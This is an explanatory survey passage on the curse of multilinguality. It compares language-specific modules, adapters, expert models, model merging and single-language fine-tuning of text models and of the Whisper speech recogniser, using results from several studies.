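In *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) built the language-specific parts into the model before training. Their model, X-MOD, uses the XLM-R Base architecture with a module for each language in every layer. Each module works like an adapter with a bottleneck of 384. The shared weights have 270 million parameters, and each language's modules add 7 million.

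The comparison model had the same design, except that all languages shared one set of modules. Both models therefore used about 277 million parameters to process a sentence. They also used the same fixed vocabulary, so adding languages didn't change how the text was split into tokens.

The team trained both designs on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages, with two controls:

| Languages | Equal updates in total | Equal examples per language |
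|---|---|---|
| 13 | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| 30 | 125,000 | 195,000 |
| 60 | 125,000 | 265,000 |
| 75 | 125,000 | 269,000 |

Only the second control kept exposure to the original 13 languages constant. The shared model got worse under both controls, so neither reduced exposure nor a change in tokenization can fully explain the decline. X-MOD's performance held steady or improved slightly, even with less exposure to each language.

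These are the average scores of the 60-language models after 265,000 updates. The models learned each task from English examples only, and the averages cover the languages they had been trained on.

| Test | X-MOD | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 62.8 | 58.8 |
| XNLI | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| Question answering (XQuAD) | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| Question answering (MLQA) | 66.7 | 64.2 |

English gained little. X-MOD scored 81.4 on finding names in English text, against 81.5 for the shared model, and led by 1.3 and 0.5 points on the two question-answering tests. Swahili gained far more, rising from 57.2 to 73.4 on names and from 62.1 to 66.9 on XNLI. This is surprising if the main problem is that high-resource languages lose capacity to the others. Sharing apparently hurts low-resource languages too, at least in how well a model can apply what it has learned in English to them.

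Modules can be a disadvantage when there are few languages. With 13, the shared model was slightly better than X-MOD after 125,000 updates. After 250,000, X-MOD was ahead in English and had almost caught up in the other languages. A module learns only from text in its own language, so it may need longer training. The 75-language X-MOD was also less stable than the smaller ones, perhaps because the 15 languages added last had very little text and their modules were rarely updated.

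With 60 languages, X-MOD also stored about 690 million parameters, compared with 277 million for the fully shared model. Pfeiffer and colleagues chose not to enlarge the shared model because it would then have needed more computation per sentence. The comparison is therefore fair in terms of computation, but it doesn't show whether X-MOD did better because its languages were separated or because it had more parameters. A fully shared model with 690 million parameters might have done as well, just as enlarging Google's speech recogniser worked as well as adding separate adapters.

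### Can adapters repair a shared model?

Pfeiffer and colleagues then tested whether adapters could help a model trained without modules. They trained an ordinary shared model for 100,000 updates, froze it, and trained MAD-X-style adapters for another 25,000 updates on each test language. For comparison, they trained X-MOD and another ordinary model for 125,000 updates.

On XNLI, scores with adapters closely followed those of the underlying shared model, falling when added languages made that model worse. X-MOD did better, and storage can't explain the difference, since 60 adapters of this size take up as much space as 60 modules. The team concludes that "the curse of multilinguality cannot be lifted post-hoc", because competition between languages has already damaged the shared weights by the time adapters are added.

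Another of their experiments supports this diagnosis. They trained two X-MOD models on different sets of languages, then froze the shared weights and added to each model the languages that only the other had been trained on. On XNLI, a language did about as well when added later as when included from the start. So a small block added to frozen weights can be enough if those weights are good. (The added languages also got token vectors and a vocabulary of their own, which may have helped.)

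But the conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The team tried only one model size, one adapter size and one way of dividing the training, and acknowledges that other divisions would be equally valid. The adapters may have had too little training, as they got a tenth of the updates used in *MAD-X*, though in that earlier study most of the improvement on low-resource languages came within 20,000 updates. The team also kept the shared weights frozen, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning all of them would have repaired the damage.

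Earlier results from translation suggest that adapters can recover much of the quality a language loses in a shared model. In *Simple, Scalable Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, Bapna, Arivazhagan and Firat (2019) trained a shared model on the same 103-language collection as Arivazhagan and colleagues, then froze it and trained separate adapters for each translation direction. For languages with a lot of data, the adapters closed most of the gap to the bilingual baselines. A small deficit remained when translating into English from the languages with the most data.

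These adapters had a bottleneck of 2,048, or 4,096 for directions where the smaller size performed worse than the bilingual baseline. At the smaller size, the adapters for one direction had about 50 million parameters, seven times as many as one language's modules in X-MOD. Adapters of this size for all 204 directions would have about 10 billion parameters, some 25 times as many as the shared model but far fewer than the 76 billion in a full set of bilingual models.

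Bapna and colleagues also found that how large an adapter must be depends on what it has to learn. When they adapted an English–French model to a collection of talks, a bottleneck of 4 was enough to get within half a BLEU point of fine-tuning all the weights. For a much more specialised collection of legal texts, they needed 2,048. Pfeiffer and colleagues' bottleneck of 384 may have been too small to make up for what a language had lost.

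In the translation experiment, the adapters brought more training data as well as more capacity. The shared model had stopped improving long before it had been trained on all the text for the largest languages, and adapter training used more of that text. For each translation direction, Bapna and colleagues also reported the best result among no adapter, the smaller adapter and the larger one, which slightly overstates the adapters' benefit. Even so, large adapters trained on plenty of data clearly recovered much of the lost quality while the shared weights stayed frozen.

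### Why separating languages might help

If languages fared worse in a shared model only because it had too few parameters, adding shared parameters should help about as much as adding separate ones for each language. Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, looked for signs that training on different languages also changes the shared parameters in conflicting ways. They trained small eight-layer models on Wikipedia text in English and one other language (Arabic, French, Russian, Hindi, Swahili or Telugu) and compared them with monolingual models.

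One experiment compared the parameter updates that different batches of text would cause during training. Two batches of English generally led to similar updates. Early in training, however, the updates from a batch of English and a batch of Arabic tended to be partly opposed. Updates from English and French also conflicted, but less.

They also froze a finished model and learned which parameters could be switched off for each language. Repeated runs for English selected almost the same parameters, while runs for two different languages agreed less, especially in the upper layers. English used many of the parameters that Arabic could most easily do without, so part of the supposedly shared network served mainly one language.

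Wang and colleagues then gave each language its own copy of one component. In the table, "own language" means the model learned the task in the test language, and "from English" means it learned the task only in English. The scores are averages over the non-English languages.

| Model | Names, own language | Word classes, own language | Questions, own language | Names, from English | Questions, from English |
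|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | 86.9 | 91.4 | 62.0 | | |
| Bilingual, fully shared | 84.7 | 88.4 | 58.6 | 57.4 | 40.1 |
| Separate feed-forward blocks | 86.5 | 90.5 | 60.9 | 13.8 | 1.7 |
| Separate adapters | 85.0 | 89.6 | 59.6 | 57.0 | 39.9 |
| One shared adapter | 84.8 | 88.5 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 41.0 |
| Separate adapters, special training | 86.1 | 90.3 | 61.4 | 61.5 | 42.4 |

Giving each language its own feed-forward blocks, which hold most of a layer's parameters, recovered between two-thirds and four-fifths of the bilingual models' deficit. But it almost destroyed the models' ability to apply what they learned in one language to the other, presumably because they no longer represented meaning in compatible ways across the two languages. Separate adapters recovered less of the deficit but preserved nearly all of this transfer. X-MOD is a similar compromise, since it also shares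 the large components and separates only small modules.

The monolingual models' lead measures more than interference, because all the models trained for the same number of steps and the bilingual ones divided that training between two languages. Each bilingual model also had to fit both languages into a 32,000-token vocabulary. The separate adapters did slightly better than the shared one when tested in a language they had learned the task in, but together they had twice as many parameters.

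The last row of the table is better evidence of conflict, because it uses the same separate adapters with a different training procedure. Before each real update, the procedure makes a trial change to the shared weights based on text in one language. It then adjusts that language's adapter so that, after such a change, the loss on held-out text is lower in all the languages. This raised the scores in every column without adding any parameters, so greater capacity can't explain the improvement. However, the method needs more computation and uses additional text, which may account for some of it.

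Separate training can also help in models hundreds of times larger. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, Bandarkar and Peng (2025) wanted to improve four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at maths problems in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on English maths and another on general text in the target language, then combined the first and last layers of the language copy with the middle layers of the maths copy. The merged models solved 21.5% of the problems, compared with 20.4% for models trained on both kinds of data together and 19.0% for the originals. The merged models are no larger than the others, so again extra parameters can't explain the difference. But the gain is small, and the conflict is between a language and a skill, not between two languages.

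### Experts for groups of languages

Giving every language its own module separates even closely related languages. In *Group then Scale*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) instead had similar languages share an expert in a mixture-of-experts model of the kind described earlier. They started with the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, an existing multilingual model. They trained it for ten steps on each of 18 languages, recorded how its parameters changed, and grouped the languages that caused similar changes.

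The changes were largest in the layers near the input and output, so the team added experts only there, one for each group. During further training, each expert learned from its own group's text, and a router learned to identify which group a token belonged to. Unlike X-MOD, the model therefore doesn't require the user to specify the language. Each version trained on a total of 6.5 billion tokens.

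| Version | Stored parameters | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 560M | 21.6 |
| Six experts, languages grouped at random | 937M | 20.9 |
| Six experts, similar languages together | 937M | 19.5 |
| Nine experts, similar languages together | 1.16B | 19.5 |

The random grouping is a control because it has the same number of parameters as the six-expert version that groups similar languages. Experts with randomly assigned languages lowered perplexity by 0.7, and grouping similar languages lowered it by another 1.4, so how the languages were divided mattered more than the additional parameters did. Random groups may have been harder for the router to recognise, which would exaggerate the benefit of similarity. The experiment didn't include an ordinary shared model with 937 million parameters.

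Adding six experts to BLOOM after its initial training improved all 18 languages in the 560-million-parameter version, but not all of them in the 1.7-billion-parameter version. In the larger model, average perplexity fell from 16.1 to 14.6, mostly because of gains in languages that BLOOM had not originally been trained on, such as German and Dutch. Results for Arabic, French and Chinese, which BLOOM already handled, were slightly worse than with ordinary further training.

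Dag and colleagues kept exposure to each language equal, built the experts in from the start, and did not assign them to languages. With other sets of 12 languages, 32 experts removed between 77% and 93% of the increase in loss from expanding to 200 languages, compared with the 83% reported earlier.

Experts helped less on text from outside the training collections. On two sets of translated sentences, 32 experts removed between 20% and 62% of the increase in loss, depending on the set and model size. On two tests of common-sense reasoning, experts raised accuracy less in the 200-language models than in the 12-language ones.

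## Training a text model further on one language

Adapters and language modules leave a model's other languages intact. Developers who need only one language don't have to protect the rest, so they can fine-tune all the weights of a multilingual model on text in that language. They can also train a new model from scratch. If they need several languages, they can fine-tune a separate copy of the multilingual model for each language or small group of languages. Researchers call these copies experts too, although each is a whole model rather than a block inside one.

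Full fine-tuning is also a fairer test of whether further training can recover the performance a language lost by sharing a model, because it can change all the weights. In the X-MOD study, adapters couldn't recover that performance, but the shared model's own weights stayed frozen.

### A head start that runs out

Longpre and colleagues compared fine-tuning with training from scratch in eight languages, using models of 2 billion parameters. For each language, they trained a new model on that language alone. They also took a checkpoint (a saved model) that they had trained on 420 languages with UniMax sampling and trained it further on just that language.

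The fine-tuned model was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. At this size, a developer with enough compute to train on 100 billion tokens would get a better model by starting from the checkpoint, and one with enough for 300 billion would get a better model by starting from scratch. The crossover came later in larger models.

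If fine-tuning fully undid the effects of sharing, the new model might match the fine-tuned one, but it shouldn't surpass it. Starting from multilingual weights seems to hold the fine-tuned model back even when every weight can change. Longpre and colleagues have no clear hypothesis about the cause. Weights that suit 420 languages may be a poor starting point for learning one language very well. Or any network that has already trained for a long time may adapt less readily than a new one, whatever languages it has seen. Fine-tuning an equally well-trained English-only checkpoint on French would help to separate these explanations.

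How much of the checkpoint's training data was in a given language doesn't obviously explain the crossover either. Training from scratch converged fastest in English, although English made up 5% of that data and each of the other test languages only 1.4%.

The comparison also leaves out the computation used to train the checkpoint. According to the paper's appendix, the checkpoint was trained on a trillion tokens, 3.5 to 7 times as many as the new models needed to overtake it. (The main text gives a billion, which is probably an error.) Fine-tuning saves computation for someone who can download a checkpoint or use it for many languages, but not for someone who has to train one first and wants only Hungarian.

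Most languages don't have enough text to reach the crossover. If about four passes over the same text are nearly as useful as new text, training on 144 to 283 billion tokens requires roughly 36 to 71 billion unique tokens. *Grow Up and Merge* (Glocker, Kukk and colleagues, 2025) counts 64 billion tokens of Swedish and 60 billion of Persian in FineWeb2, which might be enough. Estonian has 16 billion, Icelandic 4 billion and Faroese 0.2 billion, which is probably too little for the head start to disappear.

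### Experts for pairs of languages

Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, tested separate expert models, which they call X-ELMs. They chose 16 of the languages covered by XGLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained several copies of it, each on a different part of the text in those languages. A user normally runs only the expert for a sentence's language, which takes no more computation than running XGLM.

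As a baseline, they trained a single copy on all 16 languages. Every arrangement used the same total amount of training, so at 10.5 billion tokens each of eight experts got about 1.3 billion. These are the average perplexities:

| Model | After 10.5B tokens | After 21B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all 16 languages | 12.97 | 12.68 |
| Eight experts, documents grouped by the words they use | 12.70 | 12.33 |
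| Eight experts, two similar languages each | 12.19 | 11.77 |

XGLM had a perplexity of 14.74 before any further training. The experts for language pairs beat the joint model in all 16 languages, and with 10.5 billion tokens they did better on average than the joint model did with 21 billion. (The paper reports an average gain of 1.20 points, but this compares experts trained on 21 billion tokens with a joint model trained on 10.5 billion. With equal training, the gain was 0.78 or 0.91.)

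The gains varied widely by language. With 21 billion tokens, perplexity fell by 23% in Hindi but only 1% in English. The amount of training each language got may explain part of the difference. Each pair of languages got an eighth of the training regardless of how much text it had, so some languages may have had a larger share than in the joint model.

With sixteen experts, one for each language, perplexity was worse than with eight in every language except Swahili, and sometimes worse than in the joint model. The eight-expert grouping had paired Swahili with Vietnamese, a distant language, which may be why Swahili did better alone.

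An expert for a pair of languages got twice as much training as an expert for a single language, but split it between the two. At most one language in each pair can therefore have got more training than it did in its own expert, so at least seven of the 15 improvements must have come from positive transfer. A developer who wants the best Turkish model on a small budget may do better to include a related language.

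The eight experts together have 13.6 billion parameters, eight times as many as the joint model. Blevins and colleagues didn't train a joint model of that size, so the extra parameters alone may explain the gains, as with X-MOD.

The improvement in perplexity also made little difference to test scores. Without worked examples, the experts for pairs scored 57.8% at choosing the right ending for a story, and the joint model scored 56.1%. XGLM scored the same 57.8% with no further training. On XNLI, the experts scored 44.2% and the joint model 44.3%.

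### Nine versions of Llama 2

Csaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SambaLingo*, ran a similar comparison with a larger and stronger starting model. They adapted Llama 2, a mostly English model with 7 billion parameters, to Arabic, Bulgarian, Hungarian, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Slovenian, Thai and Turkish. They trained a separate version for each language, using three parts text in that language to one part English, and added 25,000 new tokens to the vocabulary. They also trained one version on all nine languages in equal shares, with an enlarged vocabulary divided evenly among them.

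Each expert used as much computation as the joint model, so the nine together used nine times as much, whereas Blevins and colleagues had kept the experts' total equal to the joint model's. Each expert in this experiment therefore saw several times as much text in its language as the joint model did, which should have given it a large advantage.

| Test, averaged over the languages it covers | Llama 2 7B | Joint model | Separate experts |
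|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) | 1.75 | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| Translation into English | 40.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 36.2 | 33.4 | 32.1 |
| Topic of a text (SIB-200) | 26.7 | 38.0 | 33.4 |
| XNLI | 39.0 | 43.4 | 43.0 |
| Choosing a story's ending | 56.4 | 65.8 | 68.0 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 69.5 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 51.0 | 54.4 | 53.5 |
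| Maths problems | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The experts had lower perplexity, but the joint model did better on five of the eight tests, and its average score was half a point higher. Several of these scores are close to what guessing would give, so the tests may be too hard to reveal a difference. The joint model used a ninth of the experts' total computation and got nearly four-fifths of their reduction in loss. Csaki and colleagues conclude that training one model on many languages may be more efficient for a developer who needs them all.

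### Does the advantage shrink in stronger models?

The experts' advantage in perplexity was 3% in *SambaLingo*, compared with 6 or 7% in the study by Blevins and colleagues. But the two studies' perplexities are on very different scales, and converting them to loss reverses the order. The experts' loss was about 7% lower than the joint model's in *SambaLingo* and at most 3% lower in the earlier study. So the figures don't establish that the advantage shrinks as models grow. The better evidence is that the experts gained nothing on most of the tests from several times as much exposure.

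There are good reasons to expect such a result. A model with 7 billion parameters has more capacity to divide among nine languages than a model with 1.7 billion has for sixteen. A strong starting model also already has much of what the tests require, such as knowledge of the world and some ability to reason, so in either kind of further training it mostly has to learn the language itself.

Csaki and colleagues' other experiments show how much the starting model matters. They adapted Llama 2 7B to Hungarian, along with an older 13-billion-parameter model that had trained on much less text. On translating from English, Llama 2 scored 53.7, while the older model scored 37.9 despite being almost twice as large. They also adapted the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to Arabic and Hungarian. After 4 billion tokens, it did at least as well as the 7-billion-parameter version did after 40 billion.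 A better starting model may therefore help a developer more than the choice between a joint model and an expert.

In much smaller models, training on each language separately still clearly helps. Glocker and colleagues trained English models with 180 and 572 million parameters and adapted them to Swedish, Icelandic, Faroese, Estonian and Persian, either one at a time or all together. They scored how efficiently each model predicts a text, on a scale where 1 matches their larger English model on the English version of the same text. In Estonian, the larger single-language model scored 0.92, the joint model of the same size 0.87, and the smaller single-language model 0.86. Sharing the model with four other languages therefore lowered the Estonian score almost as much as cutting the model to about a third of its size.

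These three studies used different languages, text and measures, so we can't tell from them how the advantage changes with model size. Finding out would require training experts and a joint model at several sizes, with the same exposure to each language. Csaki and colleagues trained a joint model only at 7 billion parameters.

### Small models for 350 languages

A tiny model trained from scratch on one low-resource language may work well, depending on the task. *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the series mentioned earlier, whose models have at most 125 million parameters. Each model has its own vocabulary and was trained for ten passes over at most a gigabyte of text, roughly 200 million tokens in English.

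The team compared them with multilingual models 36 to 80 times as large. They gave each model the first half of a sentence and measured how well it predicted the second half, so a multilingual model had a chance to identify the language first. The table shows average perplexity in 100 languages, grouped by how much text the Goldfish model had:

| Text for the Goldfish model | Languages | Goldfish, up to 125M | XGLM, 4.5B | MaLA-500, 10B |
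|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 73 | 76.9 | 78.6 | 84.7 |
| 100 MB | 22 | 102.7 | 143.9 | 121.7 |
| 5 or 10 MB | 5 | 130.5 | 183.1 | 135.0 |

The Goldfish models did better than this version of XGLM in 60 of the 102 languages they share, and better than the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM in 32 of 46. But they did better in only 2 of 30 languages than another version of XGLM, which has 7.5 billion parameters and covers mostly high-resource languages. A large model trained on few languages, with plenty of text in each, easily outperforms a Goldfish model.

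The large models' failures are probably due more to a lack of training text in the languages concerned than to a lack of capacity. BLOOM's training collection contains 1.61 terabytes of text but only 0.07 megabytes of Akan, a language with 8 million native speakers. XGLM was trained on more than 7,000 times as much Norwegian as Quechua. Chang, Arnett and colleagues also built bigram models, which predict each token only from the one before it. Even these beat BLOOM in 20 of 46 languages, presumably because they were trained on far more text in those languages than BLOOM was.

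On a test of grammar in 74 languages, the Goldfish models averaged 78.8%, slightly ahead of the 1-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 (78.0%) and Llama 3.2 (77.4%). But they did little better than guessing on tests of reasoning. On a test of choosing a story's ending, they averaged 52.3% and Gemma 3 averaged 58.5%, while guessing scores 50%. The team suggests that patterns of reasoning depend less on the language than grammar does, so training on many languages may help more with reasoning.

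A Goldfish model is therefore a reasonable choice for tasks such as judging whether a Faroese sentence is grammatical, but a poor one for answering questions about a Faroese text. The results also provide little evidence about the largest current models, since the multilingual models compared were either small or several years old.

### Forgotten languages and merged models

Fine-tuning a model on one language usually makes it worse at others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. When Blevins and colleagues trained their joint model further on four new languages and a relative of each, its perplexity in the languages left out of this training got worse by 1.91 points on average. Adding experts avoided this because the existing experts didn't change. It also worked better for all four new languages. In Azerbaijani, for example, the new expert's perplexity was 32.7, compared with 65.7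 for the joint model.

Developers can limit forgetting by mixing some of the old text into the new, as Csaki and colleagues did with English. Glocker and colleagues did the same, but their models still got somewhat worse at English. On the scale described above, the smaller adapted models scored 0.81 in English and the larger ones between 0.83 and 0.86.

Keeping an expert for every language avoids the problem but takes up space. Nine versions of Llama 2 7B contain about 63 billion parameters in total, and a service that handles all nine languages must keep every version available. It must also identify the language a user is writing in before it can choose a version.

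Merging models might avoid this problem. The simplest method averages the parameters of several models into one of the same size. Glocker and colleagues tried five methods on their single-language models, and all the merged models did worse than jointly trained ones, even with only two languages. Icelandic and Faroese, which are closely related, lost the least performance when merged, and Estonian and Persian lost the most. Adding more languages generally made the results worse. Larger models merged somewhat better than smaller ones, but the largest had only 572 million parameters.

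*One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) reports a similar result for translation with a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Replacing the merged model's last layers helped, but the best version still performed well below both the jointly and the separately fine-tuned models.

Merging can work when the models differ less. Glocker and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Tao and colleagues successfully merged a model trained further on a new language with one trained to follow instructions. Bandarkar and Peng's combination of maths and language layers, described earlier, also brought a small gain. In both cases, the models had started from the same weights, so each parameter probably still played a similar role in both models.

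Models trained separately from the beginning have no such common ground. They can store the same knowledge in different places, so averaging their parameters can mix unrelated numbers.

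## Whisper fine-tuned for one language at a time

Developers of speech recognisers also choose between one shared model and a separate copy for each language. The largest trial of separate copies started from Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual recogniser. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings and transcripts from the internet. About 117,000 hours are transcribed speech in 96 languages other than English. Another 125,000 pair non-English speech with English translations, which teach Whisper to translate, and the remaining 438,000 or so are in English.

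### Whisper with and without the other languages

Radford and colleagues also trained English-only models of the same sizes to find out whether the other languages and tasks hurt performance on English. The table shows the models' average word error rates over 14 English test sets.

| Version | Parameters | English-only | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39M | 20.1% | 24.1% |
| Base | 74M | 16.9% | 18.9% |
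| Small | 244M | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Medium | 769M | 12.4% | 12.3% |

The smallest multilingual model made about a fifth more errors than its English-only counterpart, but at 769 million parameters the difference was gone. (With a more thorough search for the best transcript, the English-only model was slightly ahead at that size, 12.3% to 12.5%, so the two are practically tied.)

Only about 65% of the multilingual models' training computation went into transcribing English, so having less English training could explain part of why the small ones did worse. Radford and colleagues also compared multilingual and English-only models trained with equal computation on English. The small multilingual models still did worse than the English-only ones, but the largest did better.

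In Google's 2021 speech experiment, the monolingual baselines stayed small while the shared model grew. Here both grew together, so the comparison is better evidence that a larger model loses less by sharing. However, the multilingual models also learned to translate and to identify languages, and they had to cover every language with a vocabulary of the same size. These differences existed at every model size, so they can't by themselves explain why the deficit disappeared, but a small model may handle them less well. Radford and colleagues also suspect that English accuracy was approaching human level, which would leave less room for any difference to show.

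There were no such baselines for the other languages. What the paper does report is that the amount of training speech in a language predicted its error rate well, accounting for 83% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. The word error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in hours $h$, which means that roughly

$$\text{WER} \propto h^{-1/4}$$

Most languages had less than 1,000 hours of training audio. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean did worse than the rule predicts. Radford and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: these languages are distant from the European ones that dominate the data, the tokenizer handles them poorly, or their transcripts are of lower quality.

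### Language modules for a small Whisper

Some later papers use "curse of multilinguality" for the gap between small and large versions of Whisper in languages with less data. This is a looser meaning, since a monolingual recogniser also gets worse when it is smaller. The error rate of the English-only Whisper rose from 12.4% to 20.1% with a smaller model.

Palmeira Ferraz, Zanon Boito and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual DistilWhisper*, tried to narrow this gap by adding language-specific modules to the 244-million-parameter version. At each step, a small gate chooses between the shared part of a layer and the module for the language. The largest Whisper, with about 1.5 billion parameters, acts as a teacher. The small model learns from correct transcripts and also from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Training minimises

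$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{transcript}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{gate}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the transcripts. The second keeps the model using its modules about half of the time, and the third measures how far the model's probabilities are from the teacher's.

Palmeira Ferraz (2023), in *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models*, compared this method with other kinds of fine-tuning in eight languages. Each language had 10,000 training clips, or about 14 hours, from Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. The study also tested the models on FLEURS, a collection they had not trained on, which contains read sentences in 102 languages. One alternative, LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them.

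| Model | Parameters | WER, Common Voice | WER, FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 (the teacher) | 1.5B | 14.9% | 12.6% |
| Whisper small | 244M | 31.4% | 29.2% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 244M | 22.0% | 30.8% |
| LoRA | 267M | 18.6% | 23.6% |
| Language modules, no teacher | 269M | 16.4% | 23.6% |
| DistilWhisper | 269M | 16.1% | 22.8% |

Fine-tuning all the weights cut the error rate on Common Voice by 9.4 points but raised it by 1.6 on FLEURS, so much of the apparent progress came from adapting to one kind of recording. DistilWhisper improved on both tests, and most of its gain came from the modules, not the teacher. But on FLEURS, the modules without a teacher did no better than a LoRA correction of almost the same size. Halving the size of that correction did not change the average error rate on either test.

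DistilWhisper closed 39% of the gap to the teacher on FLEURS, but results got worse for Catalan, Polish and Ukrainian, the three languages with the most data in Whisper's original training. The error rate for Polish rose from 18.2% to 21.4%. The other five languages improved, and the error rate for Galician, which had only nine hours of original training data, fell by half, from 33.5% to 16.7%. If the modules mainly restored capacity that languages had lost to each other, Polish should have benefited too.

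Training on more speech reduced errors even when the modules stayed the same size. In Catalan, Tamil and Thai, the average error rate on FLEURS was 24.5% for the original small model. It fell to 20.2% with 3,000 clips per language, 17.4% with 10,000 and 15.4% with 28,000, not far from the teacher's 12.5%. A shortage of training data had evidently limited accuracy in these languages.

The smallest models offer more support for the capacity explanation. *DQ-Whisper* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned three sizes of Whisper for German, Spanish, Catalan and French, with 254 to 414 hours of Common Voice in each. The average word error rate fell from 21.8% to 16.5% for the small model, from 32.8% to 20.7% for base and from 50.6% to 24.7% for tiny. Fine-tuning brought the tiny model, with 39 million parameters, close to the original small model, which is six times its size, as one would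 expect if tiny had very little capacity to divide among 99 languages.

But these models, too, had trained on the same kind of recording as the test, and without a second test we can't tell how much that mattered. In Radford and colleagues' comparison, an English-only tiny model made about 17% fewer errors than the multilingual one. The 51% drop in Shao and colleagues' experiment is much larger, so most of it probably has causes other than giving the language its own model, although languages with a smaller share of the training data may lose more by sharing a model than English does.

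### One copy for each of 102 languages

Singh and colleagues published BuzzASR, a set of single-language Whisper models, in 2026. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Whisper-large-v3, which has 1.55 billion parameters, for every language in FLEURS. They trained each copy on at most 100 hours of transcribed speech, about 10 from FLEURS and up to 90 from Common Voice. For 25 of the languages, FLEURS was the only source.

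They tried two methods. Simple fine-tuning trains all the weights on transcribed speech. Full fine-tuning first gives the model a new tokenizer for the language, then trains it on an even mixture of transcribed speech and plain text, and finally on transcribed speech alone. They included plain text because most languages have far more writing than transcribed recordings, and the decoder can learn vocabulary and grammar from it. With three settings for each method, they made 612 training runs.

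The better of the two methods beat the original Whisper in 77 languages, and the median character error rate fell from 15.5% to 7.6%. Choosing the better method by its test score flatters the result slightly. On its own, simple fine-tuning won in 65 languages and full fine-tuning in 69. These are the character error rates for some of the languages:

| Language | Original Whisper | Simple fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
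|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| Spanish | 1.8% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| French | 7.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Welsh | 12.9% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| Irish | 77.1% | 15.7% | 16.1% |
| Bengali | 34.0% | 53.9% | 7.8% |
| Georgian | 19.4% | 72.7% | 12.5% |
| Amharic | 191.4% | 49.4% | 9.1% |
| Finnish | 1.9% | 31.8% | 29.0% |

(A rate can exceed 100% because wrongly inserted characters count as errors.)

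Fine-tuning helped most in the languages where Whisper had been weakest. In the weaker half, the median error rate fell by a factor of 3.45. Languages that Whisper already handled well gained little or nothing, and results for English, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian got slightly worse. French improved in character error rate, but its best word error rate rose from 16.0% to 17.5%.

Whisper got far worse at a few languages after fine-tuning, including Finnish, Tamil, Thai and Marathi. Singh and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and think further runs might fix it. These failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a language does better in a model of its own.

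### A tokenizer for each language

Whisper's vocabulary has 51,865 tokens and favours English. The German word "Geschwindigkeit" (speed), for example, has no token of its own, so Whisper writes it as G + esch + wind + igkeit. Singh and colleagues' German tokenizer has the same number of tokens but has a single token for the whole word.

A new token needs a vector, and a random one would discard what Whisper already knows about the word. The team therefore started from the average of the old pieces:

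$$e_{\text{Geschwindigkeit}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(e_{\text{G}} + e_{\text{esch}} + e_{\text{wind}} + e_{\text{igkeit}}\right)$$

They did the same for the vectors that the decoder uses to choose its output. Tokens already in Whisper's vocabulary kept their old vectors. In a test on 17 languages, initializing the vectors this way gave a median character error rate of 7.4%, compared with 15.1% for random vectors. Adding the new tokens to the old vocabulary instead of replacing it gave 15.7%.

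For languages outside the Latin alphabet, the new tokenizers fit a median of 3.8 times as many characters into each token as Whisper's did, compared with 1.9 times for languages in Latin script. Georgian went from 0.41 to 4.58 characters per token, while English went only from 4.83 to 5.81. Having fewer tokens to generate also made the models faster. The typical speed-up was 1.6 times in Latin script and 3.5 times in a group made up of Amharic, Armenian, Georgian, Greek and Hebrew, but there was none in Chinese and Japanese.

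Languages whose tokenizers improved most also tended to improve most in accuracy, though the relationship was moderate. In Bengali, Georgian and Amharic, full fine-tuning did far better than simple fine-tuning. The extra text does not explain the difference, because when the team added it but kept Whisper's tokenizer, the error rates were 67.3%, 78.0% and 51.0%, no better than with simple fine-tuning.

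The way the models produced their transcripts may have exaggerated the difference. Singh and colleagues barred models from repeating any sequence of three tokens within a transcript, a common way to prevent loops. In Georgian, three of Whisper's tokens cover only 1.2 characters on average, so the rule forbids a lot of ordinary spelling. Three of the new tokens cover almost 14 characters, and sequences that long rarely recur. The rule probably put every model with the old tokenizer at a disadvantage in such languages. But according to the paper, the original Whisper got only 19.4% of Georgian characters wrong under the same rule, so something else must also have gone wrong in simple fine-tuning.

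### Recovered capacity or new training data?

The pattern of gains in BuzzASR fits a shortage of data better than a shortage of capacity. Singh and colleagues do cite the curse of multilinguality as one reason to expect gains from single-language models, which don't have to share their 1.55 billion parameters among 99 languages.

Whisper does not support 19 of the 102 languages, so it had to transcribe each of them as a related language, such as Asturian as Spanish. Fine-tuning improved transcription for all of them except Luo. Whisper had not been trained on these languages, so other languages could not have displaced them, and the improvement must come from learning something new. Among the 83 supported languages, 59 improved.

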